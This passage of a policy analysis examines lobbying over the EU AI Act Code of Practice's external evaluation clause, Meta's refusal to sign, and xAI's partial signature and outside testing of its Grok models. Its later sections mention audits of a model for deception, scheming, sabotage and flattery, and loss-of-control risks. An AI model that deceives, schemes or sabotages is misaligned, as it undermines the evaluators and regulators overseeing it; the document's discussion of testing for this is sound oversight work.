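The joint paper also proposed that assessors should not be able to publish their results, on the grounds that the prospect of publication could discourage companies from cooperating. Under the proposal, companies would consider assessors' reports but would not have to report disagreements with them, and they would explain their choice of assessor only if the AI Office asked.

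The last of these changes would have saved some paperwork with little loss, because the AI Office could still ask for the information. Dropping the record of disagreements would have been a greater loss. If an assessor concludes that a model is dangerous and the company releases it anyway, the company's reasons are among the most useful things a regulator could read.

Google put the objection in political terms in its shorter papers. *AI Act Code of Practice* (2025), a one-page German text for members of the Bundestag, criticised mandatory outside risk assessments at every step of development. This misdescribed the draft under discussion at the time, which required outside assessment only before release, and only for some risks.

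In its *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* (2025), written for the finance ministry, Google warned that mandatory third-party assessments could expose intellectual property and create bottlenecks. It also described the code as a burden on sectors such as car manufacturing, chemicals, pharmaceuticals, banking and insurance. The complaint about burden hardly applies to external evaluation, because only providers of models with systemic risk had that duty, and very few German manufacturers or banks are likely to become such providers.

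The same paper contains the sentence "Independent testing should be preferred", with no explanation. Google may have meant that it accepted outside testing and objected only to making it mandatory. That would fit a report published by the OECD, in which Google wrote that it "may use" additional external evaluators if it needs their expertise to judge how close a model is to the capability thresholds in its safety framework. An optional clause would not have changed that practice.

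### Did the clause go beyond the AI Act?

Microsoft and Google both argued that the draft code went beyond the Act. Microsoft wrote in April that the Act requires providers to evaluate their models without prescribing a method, and that recital 114 lets them choose internal or external testing. This is a sound reading of the text. The law firm Freshfields had likewise written in *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (2024) that the first draft introduced obligations not included in the Act.

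The code did not have to leave the choice open just because it was voluntary. Article 56 sets only a minimum for what codes should cover, and a provider that dislikes the extra commitments can refuse to sign.

The companies' best answer is that the code is less voluntary than it looks. Because the Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their own measures with the code, a commitment that goes beyond the law can become the standard for companies that never accepted it. To avoid this, the joint paper proposed separating the measures that count towards legal compliance from additional ones that signatories would only be encouraged to take. That would have removed the legal objection, but it would also have made external evaluation optional.

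Microsoft's February paper complained that the draft's copyright provisions conflated recitals with enforceable obligations, while its April paper relied on recital 114 to argue against external assessment. The two positions are compatible, because a recital can help show what an article leaves open without creating a duty. For the same reason, recital 114 should carry only modest weight in the April argument.

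Google argued that mandatory outside assessment contradicts the Act's "risk-based approach". This version of the argument is weaker, because the Act reserves its strictest duties for models with systemic risk and the second draft narrowed external assessment further. It was stronger against the first draft, which had no exemptions.

Supporters of a mandatory clause relied on comparisons with other EU laws. In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, a position statement from the think tank interface, Soder and Oueslati (2025) pointed out that the Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo an outside audit every year, even though their technology is also sensitive and the market for auditing them was also young. They asked how general-purpose models could be exempt if syringes and boilers go through third-party assessment.

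This is a good policy argument but a poor legal one. The EU's legislators wrote the platform audits into the Digital Services Act, so they could have required outside scrutiny in Article 55 of the AI Act, but they did not. Soder and Oueslati also overstated the pattern when they wrote that the EU requires external assessment in all safety-critical industries. As adopted in 2024, Article 43 of that Act lets developers of most high-risk systems, including those used in recruitment, check their own conformity without an outside body.

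### Were there enough qualified evaluators?

Microsoft wrote that "expert external assessors of model-level systemic risks are few", and Google warned of bottlenecks for the same reason. If there are too few assessors, mandatory external assessment could delay releases or lead companies to hire assessors who are not good enough.

If six companies each released four models a year, and every model needed a separate outside evaluation for four risks, there would be 96 evaluations a year. A team that took four weeks per evaluation and worked 44 weeks a year could complete 11, so nine teams could do them all. These numbers are invented, but total demand is small because few companies have models in the upper tier.

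The harder problem is specialisation, because nine teams spread over four risks leave about two for each, and a team that tests for cyberattacks cannot fill in for one that knows biological weapons. Companies also tend to release competing models at about the same time. An evaluator with only six possible customers may depend on one of them for most of its income, which threatens its independence. If the joint paper was right that a growing number of models would exceed the Act's computing threshold, the market would become larger and healthier, but only after some years of shortage.

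OpenAI's experience supports both sides. The Future of Life Institute lists three outside testers:

- the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for cyber, biological and chemical capabilities and the related safeguards
- the UK's AI Security Institute, for similar risks and for attempts to break the safeguards
- Microsoft's AI Red Team, for areas that included "frontier harms" and psychosocial harms

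So a leading developer could find capable outside testers. But two of the three were government bodies outside the EU, which choose their own work and do not sell it to any company that asks. The third belonged to a major investor in OpenAI, so its independence would be open to question. No outside tester had continuous access for more than three weeks, less than the 20 business days the final code suggests.

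Soder and Oueslati agreed with Microsoft that the field was young, but drew the opposite conclusion. They proposed making assessment mandatory, with an exemption for companies that searched for four weeks and found no evaluator. New evaluators could then expect customers, and companies could still comply if no evaluator existed yet. They also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators, and the EU and its member states to fund new ones through grants and competitions and build up public testing bodies.

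Exempting companies that search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one addresses the shortage of evaluators better than making external testing optional, which would let companies skip it even when good evaluators were available. The second draft already included such an exemption, so by February the companies were objecting to a duty that would not have applied where the shortage was real. However, guaranteed demand for evaluators cannot train a specialist in biological weapons within a few months, and much of that expertise is in governments, so public bodies may matter more than the market in that field. By September 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency had begun testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

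The companies' views on qualifications complicate their argument that evaluators are scarce. Microsoft opposed detailed qualification rules, such as a preference for PhDs in evaluation teams, because no standard yet existed for judging assessors and strict criteria could shut out people with other backgrounds. Looser criteria would make more evaluators eligible and ease the shortage. The joint paper, however, listed requirements that included proven expertise, robust security, operational feasibility and "genuine impartiality". Each requirement is reasonable, but together they would have made qualified evaluators harder to find and given a reluctant company more grounds to reject them.

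### Was the science of evaluation ready?

Microsoft also argued that the science and standards of AI evaluation were "nascent" and that nobody yet had well-founded criteria for judging whether an external test was valid. It said a mandate would use up limited safety resources without clear value. The drafters shared some of this concern and had asked in the first draft how to allow for the industry's immaturity.

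But the argument applies equally to the company's own tests. Article 55 requires evaluation whether or not the science is mature, so a provider will rely on imperfect methods in any case. If one team measures a dangerous capability badly, a separate team using different methods has some chance of noticing. When the two disagree, the company learns that its estimate is uncertain, which is worth knowing before release.

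Soder and Oueslati argued that outside testing is needed because the field is immature. Without settled methods, testers have a lot of discretion over how they test a model, and a company that tests its own model can steer towards a reassuring answer, perhaps without meaning to. Soder and Oueslati compared internal testing to writing and marking your own exam. In a mature field, where a standard prescribes the procedure, it would matter much less who did the testing.

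Microsoft's argument is stronger as a case against giving external results too much authority. An evaluator with three weeks and unfamiliar tools may miss an ability that the developer's staff found over several months, and a clean report could then make a company or regulator overconfident. The second draft partly avoided this problem by leaving the release decision with the company and treating the outside assessment as one input. A weak external test could still become a formality, and requiring companies to hire outsiders does not by itself improve the tests.

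The science is also more mature for some risks than for others. Testers can measure fairly directly whether a model finds software vulnerabilities. Harmful manipulation is much harder to measure, and Microsoft asked the drafters to remove it from the list of risks that every provider must assess. It argued that manipulation depends heavily on how a product uses a model, which makes it difficult to measure in the model alone. If that is right, both outside evaluators and the company's own staff would struggle to measure it. The argument therefore supports dropping the risk from model evaluations altogether, but gives no reason to prefer internal testing.

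### The wider case for a mandatory clause

Besides answering objections, Soder and Oueslati argued for a mandate, mainly because of conflict of interest. They said a company that profits from releasing a model should not be the only one to judge whether it is safe, and they cited the scandals at Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as proof that profit incentives undermine internal checks.

The examples support them less well than they suggest. Enron and Wirecard both had outside auditors, Arthur Andersen and EY, who approved their accounts for years. Those cases are evidence that external scrutiny can fail when the auditor depends on the client or does not look hard enough. Boeing fits better, since the US aviation regulator had delegated much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Together, the three cases suggest that an outside evaluator's independence and access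 to the relevant evidence matter at least as much as the obligation to hire one.

They also argued that a mandate would help European innovation. In their view, Europe's advantage lies in applying general-purpose models to industry rather than in building the largest ones. A car manufacturer can make its suppliers obtain certificates, but a startup that builds a product on a large company's model usually has to accept the terms on offer. Independent assessment would give the startup credible information it could not demand. The cost would be minimal for companies that spend millions or billions on training, and smaller model developers would gain from a larger and cheaper supply of evaluators.

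This claim is plausible for evaluation in general but doubtful for the tests in the code, which concern dangers such as biological weapons and large-scale cyberattacks. A startup that uses a model to summarise medical records mostly needs to know how often the model makes mistakes. The cost argument also leaves out the time safety staff would have to spend supporting the outside team, which Microsoft had stressed. That time is scarce even in a rich company, but a few weeks of support is a modest addition to the months of testing that a leading developer does anyway.

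Smaller companies would also need access to the results. The providers behind the joint paper wanted to bar assessors from publishing them and leave public reporting to the company being assessed. Soder and Oueslati proposed an accreditation scheme that would protect commercially sensitive details, but they did not explain how a startup would learn what the assessors had found.

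## Meta's objections and its refusal to sign

Microsoft and Google asked for a weaker external evaluation clause and then signed the code. Meta refused to sign any part of it, and its stated objections were broader. By October 2025, Meta wanted the EU to delete the AI Act's whole chapter on general-purpose models, including the article that provides for codes of practice.

### Criticism of the drafts

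Meta was on the reported guest list for the provider workshops. In a confidential lobbying paper in early 2025, it called the second draft "regulatory overreach" that "poses a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU". Both quotations appear in *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy. Meta's top lobbyist also warned that the company would not sign unless the drafters made significant changes.

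The warning had some force, because the code needed the largest developers to sign. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without their signatures the code would be "a joke, a massive waste of resources". In February 2025, a week after criticism from Meta and Google, Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for tech sovereignty, promised that the code would not create "any extra burden".

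The drafters later rewrote much of the text. On copyright, for example, the third draft replaced due diligence on other companies' datasets with "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about them. When Meta refused to sign, it publicly repeated the objection it had made during the drafting, that the code went beyond the scope of the AI Act. Either the revisions did not address Meta's main objection, or Meta objected to something that no revision of the code could have fixed.

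### Kaplan's statement

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced Meta's refusal to sign the code on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025, eight days after the code came out. As Kroet reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, Kaplan wrote that the code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contains "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He did not say which provisions he considered uncertain or which measures he thought went too far.

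Kaplan also cited a letter about the AI Act in which more than 40 European companies had asked for a pause, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Rejects European Commission’s AI Code of Practice, Citing ‘Overreach’*. He wrote that Meta shared their concern that overreach would slow the development of advanced models in Europe and hold back European companies that build on them. The letter supports a complaint about the law better than a complaint about the code. The Commission had already rejected a request from Mistral and other European AI companies to delay the Act by two years, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*.

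Legal uncertainty is an odd reason for Meta to refuse to sign the code, because the code's main benefit is certainty. A signatory knows which measures the AI Office will check first, whereas Meta has to persuade the AI Office that its own measures are adequate without an agreed list of what is required. Signing still carries some uncertainty, since the code gives no presumption of conformity and terms such as "similarly safe" can be disputed.

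The complaint about scope has more substance, as it did when Microsoft and Google made it, because the external evaluation clause goes beyond what the Act requires. But a voluntary code may do that, so the complaint explains Meta's refusal to sign only if Meta objected to the extra measures themselves.

The Commission's position on non-signatories applied to Meta. ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* mentioned that Meta could face more scrutiny, and MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) mentioned the code's role as the benchmark for compliance. Some months earlier, Corporate Europe Observatory had argued that Meta's message about overreach suited a Commission that had promised to cut regulation. That may explain why Meta expected the message to work, but it does not show that the message was wrong.

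### Did Meta object to external evaluation?

Kaplan's post does not mention external evaluation, and neither do the phrases that Corporate Europe Observatory quoted from the confidential paper. Meta later wrote two long papers on EU digital law, in October 2025 and March 2026. Both discuss general-purpose models, but neither mentions outside evaluators in that discussion.

Meta came closest to objecting to external evaluation in its October paper, where it argued that a duty to evaluate systemic risk without defined standards "incentivises performative assessments over substantive safety engineering" (Meta, 2025). This criticism of Article 55 applies equally to tests by a company's own staff. Meta supported it with a statement from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that no single benchmark can capture the systemic risk of these models. If so, a developer should use several methods,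 and a second team of testers is one way to add them.

Kaplan may have had the external evaluation clause in mind, since it fits his description of measures that go beyond the Act, but parts of the copyright chapter fit it just as well. The joint paper that Google sent to the German digital ministry proposed making outside assessment optional, but it does not settle the question because it does not name the companies behind it.

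A representative of an AI governance non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had pushed back on external evaluation and risk mitigation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Although the comment was about the industry as a whole, it is a reason to be cautious about treating the external evaluation clause as Meta's main grievance.

### What Meta asked German officials for

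Meta's German subsidiary, Facebook Germany GmbH, has its own entry in Germany's lobby register. The 31 August 2026 version of the entry lists ten papers under three headings that concern the AI Act (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026).

| Sent | Papers | Pages | Recipients | Meta's aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May to 13 June 2025 | 1 | 2 | Digital ministry, members of the Bundestag, economy ministry | Pause the AI Act and align it with other EU law |
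| 5 September 2025 | 1 | 3 | Economy ministry | Revise the code and the Commission's guidelines |
| 15 September 2025 | 1 | 3 | Digital ministry | Simplify EU digital law |
| 20 and 21 October 2025 | 1 | 31 | Members of the Bundestag, digital ministry | Simplify EU digital law |
| 3 February 2026 | 2 | 2 each | Digital ministry | Pause the AI Act; simplify EU digital law |
| 26 March 2026 | 3 | 2, 2 and 44 | Digital ministry | Pause the AI Act; simplify EU digital law |
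| 26 to 29 May 2026 | 1 | 3 | Digital ministry, chancellery, members of the Bundestag | Simplify EU digital law |

Microsoft and Google sent papers on the code while the experts were still drafting it. Meta's earliest paper in the table dates from May 2025, after participants had submitted their final comments, and was about the Act. Meta may have raised the code with German officials in person or through trade associations, since it belongs to Bitkom and the American Chamber of Commerce in Germany. An earlier version of the entry, Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), shows that Meta was asking for a pause in the Act by June 2025, before Kaplan announced the refusal.

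Meta wrote the 31-page October paper for a Commission consultation on simplifying digital law. It asked the EU to pause the whole Act and delete Chapter V, which contains the duties for general-purpose models. Without that chapter, providers would have no duty under the Act to evaluate their models, and the code would have no legal basis. The external evaluation clause would therefore lose its purpose without Meta having to mention it.

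Meta's central argument was that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. It pointed out that legislators added the rules for general-purpose models late, after the Commission had finished its impact assessment, and without estimating their cost. It also criticised using computing power as a measure of a model's risk. Meta wrote that a very large translation model might be almost harmless, while a small model optimised for influence operations could cause serious harm.

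That is a fair criticism of a crude measure, although the Commission can also designate a smaller model. Regulating uses alone would also miss dangers that arise before anyone builds a product, such as a model that helps its user plan a cyberattack. Meta answered that the systemic risks behind the rules "have not materialised". This claim was harder to defend by September 2026, because OpenAI had filed an incident report and the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing two of the most capable models.

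Meta softened its wording in March 2026. Responding to another consultation, it asked the EU to "reconsider" the Act's chapter on general-purpose models (Meta, 2026). It also complained that the Digital Omnibus, then still a proposal, did not fix the Act's basic problems. The legislators kept the chapter. The law firm CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) describes the main obligations for general-purpose models as generally unchanged.

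### Explanations for the refusal

Kaplan named no provisions, so journalists and campaigners have offered their own explanations. Each has some evidence, but most also apply to companies that signed.

The code limits how companies may collect copyrighted material, including from piracy sites (Music Business Worldwide, *Meta rejects EU's AI Code of Practice*). This matters particularly to Meta because, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, it trained Llama 3 on LibGen, a database of 7.5 million pirated books. In a separate section on copyright in its October 2025 paper, Meta also objects that the Act extends EU copyright rules to training in other countries.

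This is good evidence that copyright mattered to Meta, but it doesn't explain why Meta rejected the whole code. Companies can sign the chapters separately, so Meta could have done what xAI did and signed the safety and security chapter but not the copyright one. Refusing the code also didn't free Meta from the Act's requirement to have a copyright policy.

**Open release of model weights.** City AM's *Meta* presented the refusal as a conflict between EU regulation and Mark Zuckerberg's bet on open-source AI. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back or control how others modify them, so a duty to assess and reduce risks is more burdensome for it. The code would have given Meta little relief, because its open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force*.

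In October 2025, Meta complained that the rules were incompatible with open source, arguing that developers who build with other companies' components cannot always trace the data and computing power behind them. The Commission's guidelines remove much of this burden for businesses that adapt a model like Llama. According to RPC's *Navigating the AI Act*, a company that modifies a model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

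Open release doesn't by itself explain Meta's refusal to sign. Mistral also publishes model weights and had wanted to delay the Act, yet it signed. Open release also doesn't make external evaluation harder, since evaluators can download a published model. The code accepts publishing the weights as a way to provide access after release.

Meta's position aligned with that of the Trump administration, which opposed EU technology rules throughout this period. Corporate Europe Observatory cites a threat of tariffs in response to European fines and taxes, Vice President JD Vance's criticism at the Paris AI summit, and a letter from the US mission to the EU against the code. In its October 2025 paper, Meta praised the US for removing regulatory barriers and urged the EU to respect "the territorial integrity of its allies".

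US government support probably made refusing to sign less risky for Meta. It cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had the same support and signed.

Meta estimated that the Act's rules for general-purpose models cost millions of euros per release and occupy tens of full-time technical staff, but it did not show how it reached those numbers. The estimate covers the Act's rules, not the code, so refusing to sign would not avoid most of the cost. Even €10 million per release would be only about 0.02% of the $56.31 billion in revenue Meta reported for the first quarter of 2026. Delay could matter more, since finding outside evaluators and giving them time to work can take weeks, but Meta did not make this argument.

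The explanation that best fits Meta's own documents is that the company opposes regulating models at all. It was asking for a pause in the Act two months before it refused the code, and it has since asked for the rules on general-purpose models to be removed or reconsidered. Signing would have weakened that campaign, because a company that promises to carry out detailed safety measures would struggle to argue that the duties behind them are unworkable. Meta has not given this as its reason for refusing, and companies such as Google criticised the rules and signed anyway. Copyright may have added to Meta's reluctance.

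Meta's decision on another EU code is consistent with this reading. On 28 July 2026 it announced that it would sign the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which covers marking and labelling AI-generated text, images, audio and video. According to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3 turnover fines in 5 days* (2026), that code is demanding. Providers must put both signed metadata and an invisible watermark on images, audio and video that can circulate online. They must also offer a detection tool, and companies of Meta's size must offer it for free.

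Meta is willing to sign an EU code that requires substantial technical work, even under the same US administration. The labelling code regulates what AI systems produce, which is close to what Meta says the law should do, whereas the code it refused regulates how companies develop and test the models.

### What the refusal changes for Meta's models

By refusing to sign the code, Meta avoided some specific commitments but none of the Act's duties. The table shows the difference for a new model with systemic risk.

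| | Signatory of the safety and security chapter | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model, including adversarial testing | Yes | Yes |
| Look for independent external evaluators before release | Yes, unless the model is exempt | No, but it must show that its own testing is adequate |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release | Yes, unless the model is exempt | No |
| Send the AI Office a Model Report | Yes | No, but it must explain its measures |
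| Report serious incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Allow the Commission to test the model | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same |

Some of Meta's models are clearly in the upper tier. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which it released in July 2024. In its October 2025 paper, Meta stressed that such counts are imprecise and that the AI Office allows a 30% margin. Even after a 30% reduction, the figure would be about 2.7 × 10²⁵, well over the threshold. Because the model was on the market before August 2025, Meta has until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance.

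Newer models have no such grace period. Meta launched an image generator, Muse Image, on 7 July 2026. If it counts as a general-purpose model, the Act's documentation and copyright duties applied from that day. The evaluation duties would apply only if it also had systemic risk, which is more likely for a flagship language model.

If Meta built a flagship model that was much better at cyberattacks than its predecessor, it could test the model only in-house, whereas a signatory would have to look for outside evaluators. Meta could cite recital 114, which allows internal testing, and argue that its own team is as skilled as any outside one. The AI Office could still ask why Meta's methods count as state of the art when its main competitors have committed to independent testing. Meta would have a much easier case if the new model were no more capable than the old one, because it could then use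 the code's reasoning about similarly safe models.

Testing before release matters even more if Meta publishes the weights. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model, but this won't delete copies people have already downloaded. Open release lets independent researchers study the model without Meta's permission, which replaces part of the access the code would have guaranteed them. However, anyone who wants to misuse the model gets the same access at the same time.

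If revenue continued at its early 2026 rate, Meta would bring in about $225 billion a year, and the maximum fine of 3% would be roughly $6.8 billion. The actual ceiling would be somewhat lower because the Commission would use the previous year's turnover.

### From the refusal to August 2026

Meta did not soften its position on the code in the year after Kaplan's statement. In September 2025, it asked for changes to the code in the three-page paper to the economy ministry. The request makes sense because the AI Office will compare Meta with the code even though the company refused to sign it. PPC Land still described Meta as outside the general-purpose code in late July 2026, and the lobby register still listed Meta's request for a revision at the end of August.

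MLex noted on the day of the refusal that Meta would have to work out its own way to comply. In the parts of its October 2025 and March 2026 papers that deal with general-purpose models, Meta called the duties infeasible and the documentation a burden, but it did not explain how it complies, describe its own evaluations or name any outside testers of its models. Signatories commit to publishing a summary of their safety reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Meta has made no such commitment, so the AI Office may learn much more about its testing than the public does.

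The Commission's best-known case against Meta in the summer of 2026 was under the Digital Services Act rather than the AI Act. On 10 July it reached the preliminary view that the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook breached the Digital Services Act. If Meta also received one of the AI Office's requests for information in August, it had to answer questions about Article 55 for any model with systemic risk, and it could not rely on the code to explain its testing.

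## xAI's signature of the safety and security chapter only

On 31 July 2025, thirteen days after Meta refused to sign any of the code, Elon Musk's AI company xAI announced that it would sign the safety and security chapter, which contains the external evaluation clause. xAI, which develops the Grok models and now trades as SpaceXAI, did not sign the chapters on transparency and copyright. No other company on the European Commission's list has signed only part of the code.

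### What xAI announced

xAI made the announcement in a short post on X, Musk's social network, which Shah, in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, quoted for Reuters. The company wrote that it "supports AI safety" and that the AI Act and the code have a portion that promotes it. Other parts, it wrote, contain requirements that are "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and it called the copyright provisions an over-reach.

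xAI didn't specify in its post which requirements it thought harmed innovation. It may have meant the documentation rules in the transparency chapter, but it was criticizing the Act as well as the code, so it may also have meant duties that apply whether or not a company signs the code.

Companies can sign the chapters separately, so one that mainly disliked outside testing could have signed the transparency and copyright chapters and left out safety. xAI did the reverse, accepting the chapter with the external evaluation clause even though it was willing to criticise the code publicly and reject most of it. This is good evidence that the clause's final wording was acceptable to at least one developer of advanced models, but it doesn't show how xAI would have reacted to the first draft, which had no exemptions.

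### What xAI still has to show on transparency and copyright

The European Commission notes beside xAI's name that the company must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright "via alternative adequate means". For those duties, xAI, like Meta, has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are adequate.

xAI describes its approach to copyright in the summary of training data that every provider must publish. In SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), updated on 12 August for Grok 4.6, the company ticked "No" when asked whether it had signed a code with commitments to respect copyright opt-outs. It said that it does not train on posts by X users who have opted out, and that it respects instructions on web pages not to use their content to train its models.

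The form also has a question about which opt-out protocols the provider honours, and xAI did not name any. The copyright chapter is much more detailed. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), it contains five measures, and the one on respecting opt-outs while crawling the web has five points.

On piracy, SpaceXAI uses a US government list of notorious markets "as a signal" when deciding which websites to exclude. The copyright chapter also restricts collection from piracy sites, so the company's practice may be fairly close to the rules it rejected. But it has avoided a commitment that the AI Office could check point by point.

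### Possible motives

Copyright is the best-supported explanation for why xAI rejected part of the code, because xAI itself gave that reason. The company also has a lot at stake in copyright rules. It says in Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* that it builds its models partly by crawling the internet, and the 2026 training summary puts Grok's training data at more than a billion images and more than a million hours of video. But Google and OpenAI also train on web content, and both signed the copyright chapter. Copyright also doesn't explain why xAI signed the safety chapter instead of refusing the whole code, as Meta did.

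xAI said it accepted the chapter because it supports AI safety. Its conduct that summer was mixed. Two weeks before the announcement, Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI had launched its most advanced model without a system card, the safety report that other leading developers publish with a new model. xAI published one on 20 August. In the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), it described expert-level biology as the model's area of highest concern and wrote that the model significantly exceeded human expert baselines there. By then, the public had had access to the model for weeks.

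The stated motive could still be true. Musk had warned about dangerous AI for years, and by signing, xAI took on duties it had not been meeting voluntarily, at least towards the public. But the main evidence for the motive is the statement itself, which xAI had an obvious interest in making.

A third possibility is that xAI expected the chapter to add little work. Article 55 already required it to evaluate its models, and the chapter's exemptions would let it skip outside evaluators for small upgrades. xAI was already using outside testers, since the Grok 4 card cites third-party tests of the model's hacking ability. Signing also had a benefit, because the regulator would look first at whether xAI followed the chapter. This is a reasonable guess about xAI's incentives, but the company has never said it. The exemptions don't remove other work, such as the Model Report, and a developer that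 expects each model to be much stronger than the last cannot count on being exempt.

### Who the signatory is now

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and went public in June, according to Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*. The company's training summary names the provider as SpacexAI LLC, "formerly known as xAI LLC", with a representative in Tallinn, while SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives SpaceXAI as only a trading name of XAI LLC. Both names refer to the same company, which the Commission still lists as xAI.

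xAI's change of owner did not cancel its signature, and the company appears to consider itself bound, because four months after the takeover it based its next safety framework on the code's safety and security chapter.

The takeover also affects which evaluators count as independent. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Grok 4.5 was the first release since the company acquired Cursor, a startup that makes AI coding tools. Cursor ran one of the coding benchmarks for Grok 4.6. This is harmless for a coding score, but Cursor could not serve as an independent external evaluator of Grok's risks, because the code's definition excludes anyone who depends on the signatory's subsidiaries or associates.

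### xAI's safety framework

A signatory of the chapter has to write a safety framework, a document that sets out how it assesses and reduces risk. On 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) published a Risk Management Framework that listed third-party review among its methods. In December xAI (2025) issued a new version, written to comply with a Californian law on advanced AI. It relied on outsiders in several places:

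- SecureBio, RAND and two other organisations helped to identify the steps in building a biological or chemical weapon that Grok should refuse to assist with.
- Independent third parties tested Grok on realistic cyberattacks that required chaining many exploits, and found it below the level of a human professional.
- xAI said it might give vetted outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its safety publications.

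Because outside testers had found Grok weaker than a professional at hacking, xAI relied on its basic policy of refusing criminal requests and added no special safeguards against hacking. The external evaluation clause is meant to inform such decisions, but readers cannot tell who did the tests or how long they had.

xAI (2026) then rewrote the framework with effect from 30 June. It adopted the code's four mandatory risks and much of its method, with footnotes that credit the safety and security chapter. But it does not commit the company to using independent external evaluators, and it does not claim an exemption. The list of evaluation methods includes red-teaming, in which people attack the model to find its weaknesses, and xAI doesn't specify whether those people work for the company.

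The code binds xAI whether or not the framework repeats every clause, so the omission is not a breach. It is still odd that xAI mentioned outside testers more often when writing for California than when writing for the EU.

In its June framework, xAI promises a full risk assessment at least once a year, while the code generally requires one at least every six months for a company's most capable models. xAI has released models often enough that assessing each one before release would meet the code's requirement. The framework's December version set numerical limits, such as answering fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, but the June version's sections on risk contain no such figures.

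The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticised the updated frameworks of five developers, including xAI, for sometimes lacking quantitative thresholds and "genuinely independent audits". It did not attribute each gap to a particular company.

### Outside testing of the Grok models

xAI has reported some outside testing since it signed. In November 2025, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) described safety testing "largely similar" to Grok 4's. The reports on two later models are more specific. The table compares the outside tests they mention with the four risks that every signatory must examine.

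| Risk | Grok 4.20, April 2026 | Grok 4.6, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Tests of refusals in several domains, with a focus on catastrophic risk | Scale AI's benchmark of refusals on radiological and nuclear questions |
| Loss of control | Audit for deception and scheming | None reported |
| Cyberattacks | No capability test reported | Capability tests on an unrestricted version |
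| Harmful manipulation | None reported | None reported |

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that outside testers worked on an early version of the model. For Grok 4.6, they had access to a configuration without the usual restrictions, and SpaceXAI says they corroborated its own results on cyber capabilities. The code asks for this kind of access.

xAI named one outside safety tester, Scale AI, for the radiological and nuclear benchmark. It did not name the evaluators who tested cyber capabilities, refusals or deception, and in neither report did it state how long they worked or whether they had financial ties to the company. In the Grok 4.6 report, it thanked 14 evaluation partners by name, but most of them ran benchmarks on coding, engineering and office work. "Third-party" is also a looser term than the code's "independent external evaluator", which rules out financial dependence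 on the company.

Neither report shows outside evaluation of all four risks, and xAI doesn't claim an exemption in either. It doesn't have to claim one publicly, because signatories justify missing evaluations in the confidential Model Report. For example, xAI may have told the AI Office that Grok 4.20 was similarly safe for manipulation. Its success rate in a persuasion game was 8%, compared with 13% for Grok 4.

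The exemption would have been harder to justify for cyberattacks. Grok 4.20 solved 53% of the hacking challenges in one benchmark, up from Grok 4's 43%. xAI argued that this did not exceed "the current frontier of capabilities" and so did not substantially increase the risk. The code's second draft accepted such comparisons with what competitors already sell, but the final text rarely allows them.

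The scores for Grok 4.6 show how the exemption might apply to a smaller upgrade. The company ran these tests without its production safeguards.

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known software vulnerabilities (CyberGym) | 79.0% | 79.7% |
| Exploiting flaws in web applications (CVE-Bench) | 35.2% | 39.8% |
| Multiple-choice questions on hacking (WMDP-Cyber) | 83.2% | 90.1% |
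| Solving problems in virology experiments (VCT) | 65.5% | 67.4% |
| Finding the main mistake in a lab protocol (ProtocolQA) | 87.0% | 79.6% |

All three cyber scores rose, two of them by more than four points, so it makes sense that xAI used outside evaluators for this risk. The biology results were mixed. SpaceXAI called the gain in dangerous biological ability limited, which is close to the code's allowance for minor increases that add no material risk. To use that allowance, xAI would have to defend the higher virology score, and the AI Office would need to already have a Model Report on Grok 4.5.

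The Grok 4.6 report also contains no test of manipulation, and its only tests related to loss of control measure dishonesty and flattery. For Grok 4.20, xAI had also run an automated audit for sabotage. The company wrote that Grok 4.6 scored below its framework's safety thresholds for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, but it published no figures, so outsiders can't check this. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) identifies a wider problem: providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions.

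### Release speed

Time may be a bigger obstacle than willingness. Grok 4.5 came out in early July 2026, initially without a model card, according to Park. Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August, and *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the next release on 21 September. The releases were about five and six weeks apart.

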